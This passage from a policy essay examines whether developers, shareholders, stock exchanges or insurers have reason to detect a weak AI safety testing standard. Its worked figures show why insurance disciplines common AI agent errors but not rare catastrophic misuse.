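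Suppose SAFA's tests miss a model's ability to break into hospital computers, and criminals use the model to attack hospitals. The hospitals and their patients would bear the first losses. They might sue the developer, but the developer could cite its compliance with SAFA's standard as evidence of care. A court need not accept this, but a weak standard that failed to prevent the attack might also reduce the developer's losses. SAFA would mainly lose its reputation.

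Shareholders in a listed company would lose money if an accident damaged it, so they have a reason to read the examiner's report, and the stock exchange has some reason to satisfy them. But the exchange's direct customers are the companies that choose to list there, and neither the exchange nor the shareholders would normally pay for all the harm to outsiders.

An insurer is in a better position to notice a weak standard, at least for common accidents. Suppose 1,000 certified businesses each pay $30,000 a year for cover, $30 million in all. If 2 per cent of them claim $1 million each, the insurer pays out $20 million and has $10 million left before other costs. If a lax standard doubles the number of claims, it pays out $40 million and loses $10 million. It would find out within a year or so and could demand stricter tests.

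Insurance is a weaker check on rare disasters because policies limit what the insurer pays. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $50 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the insurer's expected cost is only $50,000. The insurer therefore has little financial reason to pay more than $50,000 a year for a test, even one that would prevent the disaster. The policy may also exclude such events, and an insurer with no past claims to study can only guess at the odds. Insurance is thus most useful for the everyday mistakes of AI agents and least useful for the attacks and biological threats that Hassabis wants a standards body to test for.
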